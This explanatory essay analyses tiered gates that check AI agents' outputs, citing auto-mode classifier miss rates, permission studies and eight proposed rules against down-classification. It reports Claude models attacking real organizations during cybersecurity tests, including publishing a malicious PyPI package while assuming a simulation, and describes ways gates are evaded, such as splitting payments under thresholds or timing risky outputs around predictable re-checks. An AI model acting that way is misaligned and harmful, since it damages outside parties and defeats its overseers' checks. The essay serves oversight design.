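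The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the relevant documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

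OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its interpretation where critics could find it, but its argument is weak for a safety rule. The company rated the model High in cybersecurity, but whether the disputed safeguards applied depended on a separate judgement about the model's autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well. To be cautious, it would have assumed that the model had this autonomy, as it had done with biology for ChatGPT agent.

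A company can therefore raise a model's class and still avoid some of the checks by reading the requirements narrowly. SB 53 offers limited protection against this, because each company writes its own framework and can change it. In Nolan's report, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Because the clarification came out with the model, outsiders could not challenge it before OpenAI relied on it.

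## Tiers in a gate that checks AI outputs

AI companies rate a whole model before release, but a gate has to rate every output the model submits. An output is anything the gate can approve or refuse separately, such as a command, an edit to a file or a payment. Its *true hazard class* reflects the harm it could do if it took effect unchecked. Its *assigned class* is the one the gate uses to choose a tier. Down-classification makes the assigned class lower than the true one.

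An output's true hazard class depends on the context in which it is used as well as on the output itself. A command that deletes a database table does little harm in a test copy but could ruin a company on the live system. The gate has to estimate the class before the command runs, using the information it has about the command and the database.

### What a perfect strict check misses

The strictest check anyone has proposed for the top tier is a mathematical proof that the output meets a written safety specification. Suppose a gate with two tiers uses such a check for high-hazard outputs and a light check for the rest. It handles 10,000 outputs a day, of which 2 percent are truly high-hazard, and it puts 5 percent of those in the light tier:

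10,000 × 0.02 = 200 high-hazard outputs

200 × 0.05 = 10 high-hazard outputs in the light tier

Ten dangerous outputs a day then miss the strict check, however sound it is. The number that take effect also depends on how many each check fails to catch:

dangerous outputs passed = 200 × (d × L + (1 − d) × S)

Here d is the share of high-hazard outputs in the light tier, L is the share of those that the light check misses, and S is the share that the strict check misses. If the light check catches none of them, L is 1, and the results are:

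| Share put in the light tier (d) | Share the strict check misses (S) | Dangerous outputs passed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 1% | about 12 |
| 5% | 0% | 10 |
| 1% | 1% | about 4 |

Once the strict check is good, most of the remaining danger comes from errors in assigning the class. Replacing a strict check that misses 1 percent with a perfect one stops about two more dangerous outputs a day, while cutting the classification errors from 5 percent to 1 percent stops about eight more.

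### Four ways to assign the class

The easiest method is to let the proposer label its own output. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands), does this by default. According to *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), the model labels the risk of each action, and a threshold decides which actions must wait for a person. The threshold is initially set to high, so an action the model labels medium goes ahead. The proposer usually knows most about its aim, as Boeing did about MCAS, but a low label also gets its work through faster. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, report that OpenHands has since added analyzers based on fixed rules. The most severe verdict applies, and an analyzer that fails counts as a high-risk verdict.

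Agents also rely on labels from the people who make their tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, lets makers state whether a tool only reads data or can destroy data. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools and found that 58.8 percent had no such labels. Of the 194 servers that offered tools, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had none, so makers seem to decide once for a whole server. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a census of 98,291 tools, adds that the presence of a label is weak evidence that anyone chose it.

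A second method uses fixed rules based on the tools and permissions an action involves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode called Accept Edits that approves file edits and a set list of commands inside the working folder. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) includes `rm`, which deletes files, in that list. Such rules are fast and predictable, and a model's arguments can't change the result. But they don't account for what a command affects, and the same `rm` command can delete a scratch file or a week of work with no other copy.

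A tool also has to be found before rules can classify it. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two people reviewed 40 software repositories and identified 319 destructive tools. An automatic extractor flagged only 54 of them. It missed 131 entirely and found the other 134 but did not recognize them as destructive.

Users write rules too, often to save themselves trouble. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule that always allows certain shell commands. Some of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. With such rules, the people the gate is meant to protect assign commands to a lower hazard tier.

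Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a third method, a separate model that judges the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without a check, as do actions that the user has chosen to allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is another AI model that can block the action.

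In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside user rules broad enough to let a model run any code, because commands allowed by those rules would otherwise skip the classifier. Rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval still apply first, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The classifier is itself a tiered gate. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, and only the actions it flags go to a second stage that reasons at length. Anthropic tested both stages on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and on 10,000 ordinary ones. The first stage missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Even with a perfect second stage, the classifier would still have missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous actions, because the first stage didn't pass them on.

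The 17 percent figure is rough because it comes from a sample of only 52 dangerous actions, which is consistent with a true rate of about 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In the 10,000-output example, a sorter that missed 17 percent of high-hazard outputs would put 34 of them a day in the light tier.

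In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode a much harder test, using 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was not. They judged 253 resulting actions that changed something, and found that auto mode let through 81 percent of the dangerous ones. The classifier missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous actions it received, but it never received edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the actions. The two rates imply that about 36 percent of the dangerous actions passed under a fixed rule, without any model judging them. Because the requests were deliberately ambiguous, the results don't show how auto mode performs in ordinary use, but they do show that the second tier was not reliably low-hazard.

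The fourth method is to ask a person. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

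| Who decides | Test | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 52 dangerous and 10,000 ordinary actions at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Classifier | Ambiguous requests by Ji and colleagues | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Fixed rules and classifier | The same ambiguous requests | 81.0% | – |
| Auto mode | Commands planted in the tester study | 11% | – |
| Person | The same planted commands | 86.4% | – |

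The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The low figure is still plausible, because Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. But they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so people seem to think harder when the question is larger and comes up less often.

Adding human review to the classifier would have helped little in this study. Auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those, or about 5 percent. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognize as dangerous.

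### How the MCAS routes apply to outputs

Boeing described MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and a command can have an equally harmless name. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed the exact command the user had requested. In the first, a deployment tool also replaced the program in a source file with a comment. In the second, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. The harmful code was in compiled files that the approver could not easily read.

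The same work tested a remedy for this, an approver called CAPER that runs each command in an isolated copy of the system and receives a short report of what changed. CAPER blocked both commands, and the agent then found safe ways to finish both tasks, copying the source files itself in the first and backing up the database in the second. The typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. But a trial run reveals only the effects that the copy can reproduce, and Boeing's simulator tests had the same limit.

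Splitting a large change into small ones can put every part in a lower class than the whole. Suppose a rule sends payments above $10,000 to the strict tier. An agent that pays $99,000 in 11 installments of $9,000 never triggers it, whether the agent is evading the rule or following an invoice schedule. For this reason, auto mode treats a chain of commands as a single action, and if an agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge the program's contents. It also checks tasks that one agent hands to another, because the second agent receives its instructions as though a user had written them. These checks don't add up actions that an agent takes separately over several hours. The certification of the MAX had a similar weakness.

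The closest parallel to the 2016 expansion of MCAS is a tool that changes after a user approves it. A user may allow a tool because its description is harmless, and the tool's maker may later add new abilities without updating the description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers revise descriptions whenever they change the code, and that software using a tool should disable it or choose a safer one if it doesn't match its description. A gate can also apply an approval too broadly when the tool hasn't changed. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes treated a user's consent to one action as consent to a similar but more damaging one.

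The second tier of auto mode depends on response credit. Anthropic lets project edits through partly because users can review them later in version control, which records every change to a file. That argument is reasonable for ordinary source code, which usually does nothing until somebody runs it, but weaker for a file that another program reads and acts on within seconds. Ji and colleagues found the worst results in cleanup tasks, where auto mode let through 92.9 percent of the dangerous actions. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record a system's state instead. Anthropic's description of auto mode includes no figure for how often users review such edits in time.

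### Models that misjudged the stakes

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and assessed the models' behavior. All the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

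Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. To reach its target, the model registered an account with a disposable email address and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. All 15 systems probably belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them, which limited the harm.

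The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. That belief determined the hazard class of everything it did, because publishing a malicious package is harmless in a sealed exercise but an attack on strangers anywhere else. The model understood the action and had the skill to carry it out, but it misjudged the stakes.

The model had the evidence to make a better judgement. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the preceding events, and they judged 79 percent to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence as signs of a real system in about 1 percent of its actions. At one point it wrote that the protection on PyPI's registration page looked like the real internet, and that uploading to the real PyPI would not be acceptable. It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet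 was simulated.

Anthropic also replayed the incident with stronger signs that the surroundings were real. When the model was about to commit to the plan, it said the target might be real in about 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent without the stronger signs. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of them, much as before. It abandoned the original upload route only when a line in the results explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of the replays.

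This closely resembles bent judgement. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased toward that conclusion. Deception is harder to establish. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers when questioned, and tools that interpret its internal activity gave weak evidence of unspoken doubts. But Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

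The other incidents involved different mistakes about the stakes:

- An unreleased research model tested whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognized a real company and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. When asked who had authorized the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had.
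- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It went on to break into another organization's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise.

No gate of this kind was running during the tests, so the incidents do not show a gate failing. Anthropic later ran its safeguards on the records of the first three incidents. Auto mode would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's and 7 percent of the research model's. The last figure may be low because the classifier was instructed not to block normal capture-the-flag activity, and these attacks looked like that activity. If so, an exemption meant for harmless exercises would have covered attacks on real companies.

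A separate monitor, designed to review records afterward, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. A reviewer that reads the proposer's account of the stakes can therefore repeat the proposer's mistake, so auto mode withholds the agent's own text from its classifier. But withholding that text can also hide harm, since in the research model's incident the monitor caught the harm only because the model had written about it.

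In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is unclear how often they would mistake a real environment for a simulated one. A model that behaves well whenever it thinks the stakes are real could still cause serious harm if it made that mistake.

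### A gate with no tiers

One way to avoid sorting errors is to put every output through the same strict check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three parts. A world model predicts what an output would do, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. The method can check an output without any information about the AI that produced it. A gate with a complete specification could check a spelling correction and a database change the same way, so nobody would have to guess beforehand which was dangerous. The ten misplaced outputs in the example would then get the strict check too.

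The usual objection is that fully checking every output would cost too much and take too long. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees impose "a very high burden" even for fairly simple properties of software. At half an hour per full check, as in the earlier example, 10,000 outputs a day would require about 625 engineers. With tiers, engineers would fully check the 190 high-hazard outputs that the gate sorts correctly. If the gate also sent 2 percent of the harmless outputs to the strict tier by mistake, the total would be 386 checks a day, which would require about 24 engineers. Full checks would also delay agents, which may need approval hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

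This reply is getting weaker, because AI can do more of the work. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (Dalrymple, 2025) explains that ARIA, the UK's research agency, dropped a plan to fund specialized AI for its guaranteed-safety program because ordinary frontier models were likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Checking a proof can also take much less work than finding one, so a gate could require the proposer to supply a proof with each output and then only have to check it. Some less rigorous checks are already cheap enough to use on every output. At the $0.019 per task reported in *Shall We Approve?*, using the trial-run check on 10,000 tasks a day would cost about $190 a day.

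Writing the specification is a harder problem than finding the resources for the checks. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (one that would cover everything people might want in every context). An AI that does general work would need a specification near the top of that scale before a gate could safely treat all its outputs alike. They accept that specifications get harder to write as a system's tasks become more open-ended, and give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. If a specification leaves out a type of harm, the gate in effect puts every output in the lowest class for that harm, even though all the proofs are correct.

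The world model can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if its chance of being wrong at each step is at most e, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − e)ⁿ. If e were 1 in 1,000, for example, the guarantee for a 1,000-step task would fall to about 37 percent. They respond that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The MCAS assessment lacked this advantage.

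The agency's program has since scaled back its aims for gates. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's May 2026 statement of aims, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on such a gatekeeper has become less likely. The program now concentrates on tools for mathematical verification, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

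Even the original proposal relied on tiers to some extent. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove safety "above some risk or capability thresholds", so somebody has to decide which systems are above them. A narrower gate requires the same decision about each output. A company could probably specify safe payments completely, with limits on amounts and a list of approved recipients, and prove that every payment complies. But it would first need a rule for recognizing payments, and an output that redirects money without looking like a payment, such as a change to a supplier's bank details, could still get a lighter check.

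## Rules that make convenient down-classification harder

Eight rules could make it harder to put a dangerous output in a tier with weaker checks, whether by mistake or on purpose. None requires proof of intent, and each addresses something that went wrong with MCAS.

| Rule | What happened with MCAS |
|---|---|
| 1. Start in the top tier and require evidence to move down | Boeing kept its classes after a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond |
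| 2. Class by effect before mitigation | The major class depended on a quick response from pilots |
| 3. Announce every functional change | Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to speed trim |
| 4. Compute the class from reach and reversibility | FAA staff relied on descriptions that did not show what MCAS could do |
| 5. Separate the classifier from the proposer | Boeing's teams assessed the systems they had designed |
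| 6. Class a bundle by its worst part and count related changes together | The certification process handled separate changes well but not their combined effect |
| 7. Let approval lapse when something changes | Boeing did not redo the failure analysis after it expanded MCAS |
| 8. Re-check a random share of the light tier | People outside Boeing had little reason to look closely at a function that seemed low-risk |

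### 1. Start in the top tier and require evidence to move down

If every output starts in the strict tier, an output that nobody has thought about gets the full check instead of only the light one. More than half of the tools in the MCP sample had no label showing whether they could destroy data. Under this rule, a gate would treat them as destructive until someone showed otherwise.

Meta applies a version of the rule to code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which code changes can go live without a human reviewer. Many of these changes come from an AI agent that follows a *runbook*, a set of instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code.

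A runbook's changes can skip human review only if, over the past 60 days, the runbook had no production incidents, few reversals, few rejections by human reviewers and enough changes to judge by. A machine-learning model also ranks each change by how likely it is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 20 percent of changes qualify, but the limit rises to 50 percent for a runbook with a strong record. An AI reviewer must then find nothing risky in the change and be at least 8 out of 10 confident.

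RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and put about 332,000 of them live. The changes it reviewed had one-third the reversal rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Lower rates are expected, because RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to it at random. The figures suggest that Meta's light tier is safer than the rest, but they don't measure how many dangerous changes it contains.

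The rule burdens new kinds of work, which have no record yet, and rare work, which may never build one up. A clean record can also mislead, because the next change may be unlike the earlier ones. Months without incidents always look like a reason to loosen the threshold. Meta relaxed one threshold from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent and saw no loss of safety, but incidents are rare and may surface late.

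### 2. Class by effect before mitigation

Recommendation 6.2 of the Joint Authorities Technical Review proposes re-examining every major hazard that relies on crew action. The FAA would decide whether the design needed more protection, taking into account everything else that would be happening in the cockpit.

A gate for AI outputs would give every output two hazard classes, one that ignores mitigations such as a human reviewer, a backup or a test environment, and one that counts them. The gate would use the first class unless someone had measured how well the mitigation works. In Anthropic's tester study, people refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. Human approval would therefore remove only about a seventh of the risk, too little to justify a lower class.

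The rule also covers a model's beliefs about its environment. Claude Mythos 5 mistook the internet for a simulation when it published a malicious package on PyPI. Under this rule, the upload would have stayed in the top tier until someone other than the model confirmed that the repository was fake.

Taken literally, the rule would put almost everything in the top class, because an edit to nearly any important program can do serious harm if nobody tests or reviews it. Recommendation 6.2 is more practical because it singles out hazards that depend on a person. A gate could do the same: a tested automatic mitigation, such as a backup that an operator restored last week, could lower the class immediately, while any class that depends on human attention would require a second review.

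### 3. Announce every functional change

Recommendation 4.5 of the Joint Authorities Technical Review would have manufacturers announce every functional change, whatever its provisional class. The people who might question a function would then learn of it even if its class was low. A related recommendation would have the FAA refuse descriptions scattered across several documents, as the description of MCAS was.

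A gate for software can compare what a program is able to do before and after an edit, so it doesn't have to rely on the proposer to admit a change. Suppose an edit lets a billing program contact a new website, read the customer list or run itself every night. The gate can report these new abilities to whoever is responsible for the program, even if the edit goes to the light tier.

Nobody would read 10,000 notices a day, so the gate would have to exempt changes that add no new ability, such as spelling corrections. But proposers would then have a reason to label their changes "no functional change", and they may do so too easily. Programmers already make this claim about *refactoring*, which means restructuring code without changing what it does.

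*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey on how willing people were to accept code changes without asking for an explanation, once the changes had passed automated tests. They were less willing when an AI had written the change, and the gap was largest for refactoring. Reviewers seem especially reluctant to trust an AI's claim that a change leaves the code's behavior the same. A gate can test this claim by running the old and new versions on the same inputs, but the test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try.

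### 4. Compute the class from what an output can touch and whether anyone can undo it

A proposer can describe an output however it likes, but it has less control over what the output can reach and whether the effects are reversible. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades AI agents' actions on these two facts, based on the details of each request as well as the tool. Sending an email to someone outside the company gets a higher grade than drafting it, which is reversible and has little impact. Deleting records with a narrow filter can get a lower grade than deleting them with the same tool and no filter. These grades are research labels, not a security standard.

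*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes by how reversible they are. The last class covers creating other agents or giving them credentials, which extends what the agent can do. When agents are judged only by their actions, one that works entirely alone but can only read data ranks as less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. The approval step does little to lower the assistant's risk ranking, which is consistent with how often the testers approved dangerous commands.

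An approver that reads only the text of a command may not be able to tell what the command will affect. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and then compiles the program again. A file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command deletes only the build folder in one project and the source code and its whole history in another.

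CAPER, the approver that first runs each command in an isolated copy, can tell them apart because it observes the effects. Its developers compared it with six other systems on two sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Harmful outcomes with CAPER | Harmful outcomes with the best of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| 682 software requests that could lead to harm | 6.7% | 14.8% |
| 102 requests to run a tool that hides destructive code | 7.8% | 35.3% |

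The developers built the second set themselves, which may favor CAPER. But they also paired each dangerous task with a harmless version that had the same request and command, and CAPER blocked only 1.0 percent of the harmless versions. Approvers that read only text tended to treat the two versions alike. Observing a command's effects reduced both harm and the number of harmless commands blocked, while predicting the effects reduced only harm.

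The isolated copy has no network connection, so CAPER can report that a command tried to contact an outside server but not what would have happened next. The grading scale also needs the right level of detail. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that a coarse scale blocks safe actions, while a very fine one is hard to maintain.

A harder problem is that an agent with an administrator's password can reach almost everything, so a gate that counts potential reach would put nearly all of the agent's commands in the top tier. This is partly desirable, because a proposer who wants a lower class then has to narrow the agent's permissions, which makes the agent less dangerous in a way that rewording a description does not.

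### 5. Separate the classifier from the proposer

The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish whether Boeing had an independent group coordinating its safety analyses. It found that each team assessed the safety of the system it had designed. In Recommendation 6.7, it asked the FAA to encourage manufacturers to set up a safety group outside the design organization, with the authority to influence the design.

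Claude Code's auto mode separates the two jobs with a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier missed more dangerous actions. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. An independent classifier therefore still needs information about an action's purpose, and that information should come from the user.

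The people who set the thresholds also need to be independent. According to Adams and colleagues, each organization within Meta can choose its own. One has relaxed its risk score threshold for automated changes so far that it effectively filters nothing, and relies on the AI reviewer instead. This may be harmless, but it lets the people who gain from quicker reviews decide how much review there should be. A central team could set a minimum standard that other teams may tighten but not loosen.

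Having outsiders classify hazards costs money, and they usually know less about a system than its designers do, which is why regulators delegate in the first place. An AI model that checks another may also share its blind spots, especially if the same company trained both. When Anthropic described auto mode, for example, the classifier was itself a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6.

In the Mythos 5 incident, separate copies of the same model recognized most of the signs that the system was real. This suggests that a fresh look at the facts may help even when the reviewer is the same model as the proposer, though one incident is not enough to settle the question.

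### 6. Class a bundle by its worst part, and add up small changes

US federal agencies class their computer systems by the worst part. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), an agency rates how much harm would follow if information leaked (confidentiality), if someone altered or destroyed it (integrity) or if people could not get to it (availability). For each of the three, the system takes the highest rating of any information it holds. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this the "high water mark" and gives the example of a power plant's control system:

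| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Low | High | High |

NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) combines the three ratings into one, again by taking the highest, so the control system counts as high-impact. It uses the highest because a breach of one kind usually leads to the others eventually. Averaging would understate the danger, because if low counts as 1 and high as 3, the control system averages 2.3, which is closer to moderate than to high.

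*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) similarly rates an example AI agent that uses outside tools as high-risk, even though its scores average 2.08 across twelve dimensions of risk. The agent is rated high-risk because it scores 3 for its reach into other systems and 3 for the number of ways data can leak out.

If 49 spelling corrections were bundled with one change to the login code, a gate would send them all to the strict tier. The proposer can avoid this by splitting the bundle, which is fine if the login change still gets the strict check. But splitting can also turn one dangerous change into several that look harmless. In the earlier example of 11 payments of $9,000, even the worst part is below the $10,000 limit.

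The gate therefore also has to add up related outputs. If it added up all payments to the same recipient within a month, the second payment would take the total past $10,000. Grouping outputs by what they affect works better than grouping them by who submitted them, because several agents can share a job. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that agents working together can carry out an action that none of them could alone.

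Deciding which changes are related is hard. A busy team may edit the same program hundreds of times a week, and if the running total never reset, everything the team did would end up in the strict tier. One solution is to check the combined result strictly once the total passes a limit, then reset the total to zero.

NIST also lets agencies adapt the controls that a class requires, or replace some with others, without changing the class itself. This keeps the class accurate and the exceptions visible. But it can also leave a high class with weak checks, which critics said had happened with OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex.

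### 7. Let approval lapse when the output or its assumptions change

A hazard classification can become wrong even if the design doesn't change. Boeing justified some of its exceptions for the MAX by assuming that pilots would already have experience on the previous 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and that the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX. Boeing recorded its assumptions separately from the requirements that depended on them, and the reviewers saw no obvious process for checking that the assumptions stayed valid.

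With every approval, a gate could store a digital fingerprint of the output and of every file it uses, which changes if any of them changes. It could also store a list of assumptions that software can test, such as "this database is a test copy" or "a backup from the last 24 hours exists". Before each use, the gate would check both and return the output to the strict tier if the fingerprint had changed or an assumption no longer held. Auto mode already does something similar. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work.

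Permanent approvals make down-classification easier. If a user approves `make clean` and tells the agent not to ask again, that approval also covers whatever the command will delete after someone edits the project file. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands.

Modern programs depend on many components that change every week, so approvals would lapse constantly, often for trivial reasons. Letting someone decide which changes matter would allow the kind of decision Boeing made when it judged that high speed was still the critical case for MCAS. It would be safer for the gate to recompute the output's reach automatically after each change and require a new strict check only if the result differs. The gate could still test only the assumptions that someone wrote down.

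### 8. Send a random share of the light tier through the strict check

The first seven rules should reduce the number of misclassified outputs, but an operator also needs to know how many remain. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses separate lanes for low-risk and high-risk code changes. It calls misclassifying a high-risk change a potentially critical drawback and suggests continuously monitoring how changes are routed. Random re-checks are one way to monitor routing.

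In the 10,000-output example, the gate sends 196 of the 9,800 harmless outputs to the strict tier by mistake. The light tier therefore contains 9,604 harmless outputs and 10 dangerous ones, so about 0.1 percent of it is misplaced. If the strict check recognizes every dangerous output, the chance that 3,000 random re-checks find at least one is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Re-checking 1 percent of the light tier means about 96 outputs a day, so 3,000 re-checks take about a month. Each re-check takes half an hour, so the work needs about six engineers in addition to the 24 who already work on the strict tier.

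During that month, about 300 dangerous outputs pass through the light tier, and the re-checks catch about three of them. Random re-checking is therefore a poor filter, but it is useful because each dangerous output it catches shows the operator how the sorting failed. Correcting that flaw may stop many similar outputs.

#### What a clean month proves

If the re-checks find nothing, statisticians can still put a limit on the share of misplaced outputs. If that share is p, the chance that n random re-checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time is the upper limit, at 95 percent confidence:

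(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean re-checks, the operator can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.1 percent of the light tier is misplaced. But 0.1 percent of this light tier is about ten dangerous outputs a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 30,000 clean re-checks, or about ten months at the same rate.

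The same arithmetic applies to the clean records that Meta requires. Three hundred changes without an incident show only that a runbook's incident rate is probably below 1 percent.

The limit also depends on the quality of the strict check. If the check recognizes only 90 percent of dangerous outputs, the limit rises to about 3.3 ÷ n. If the check relies on the same wrong assumption as the sorting, it may recognize none of them, in which case a clean result is no evidence of safety.

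#### Why the proposer must not be able to predict the sample

The calculation assumes that every output in the light tier is equally likely to be re-checked. If the gate instead re-checks every hundredth output, a proposer with that information can put its dangerous outputs in the other 99 positions, and the re-checks will find none of them, no matter how many there are.

This can happen without deliberate planning. If re-checks fall mostly in office hours, or mostly on long outputs, risky work gets through more often at night or in short pieces. A model trained to get its work approved may then learn to submit it that way. The gate should therefore choose which outputs to re-check only after the proposer has submitted them, using random numbers that the proposer cannot see.

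The operator can still re-check suspicious outputs more often, as long as every output has some chance of selection. Suppose half of the misplaced outputs fall just below a threshold, in a group that makes up a tenth of the light tier. About 0.5 percent of that group is then misplaced, so roughly 600 re-checks within it would find at least one misplaced output with 95 percent probability. At 96 re-checks a day, that takes about six days instead of a month.

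The rules also have to specify whether a sampled output is held until its re-check finishes. Holding sampled outputs delays one light-tier output in a hundred. Without a hold, the re-check may discover harm only after it has happened, so sampled outputs whose effects can't be undone should be held.

### When too much goes to the top tier

Most of these rules push outputs into higher tiers, and the main objection to them is that people will avoid a gate that is too strict. Delay is one reason. False rejections are another, and they multiply when harmless outputs fill the strict tier. Suppose the strict check wrongly rejects 2 percent of harmless outputs:

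| | Harmless outputs checked strictly per day | False rejections | Correct rejections, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the strict tier | 9,800 | 196 | 200 |
| Tiered gate from the earlier example | 196 | about 4 | 190 |

If every output goes through the strict tier, about half of all rejections are wrong, and people will learn to ignore them or look for a way around the gate. If people take a quarter of the dangerous outputs around it, 50 a day take effect unchecked. The tiered gate puts ten a day in the light tier. Assuming that nobody bypasses the tiered gate, a gate without tiers does worse once people take more than 5 percent of the dangerous outputs around it, even with a perfect strict check.

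People avoid gates that interrupt them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Some of these probably run on isolated machines, where skipping prompts can be reasonable. But the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers toward skipping the checks entirely. Anthropic says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

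The stricter-looking process was not safer either. Anthropic examined sessions its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of those where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions are not typical, an AI model graded them, and Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the result is consistent with the tester study.

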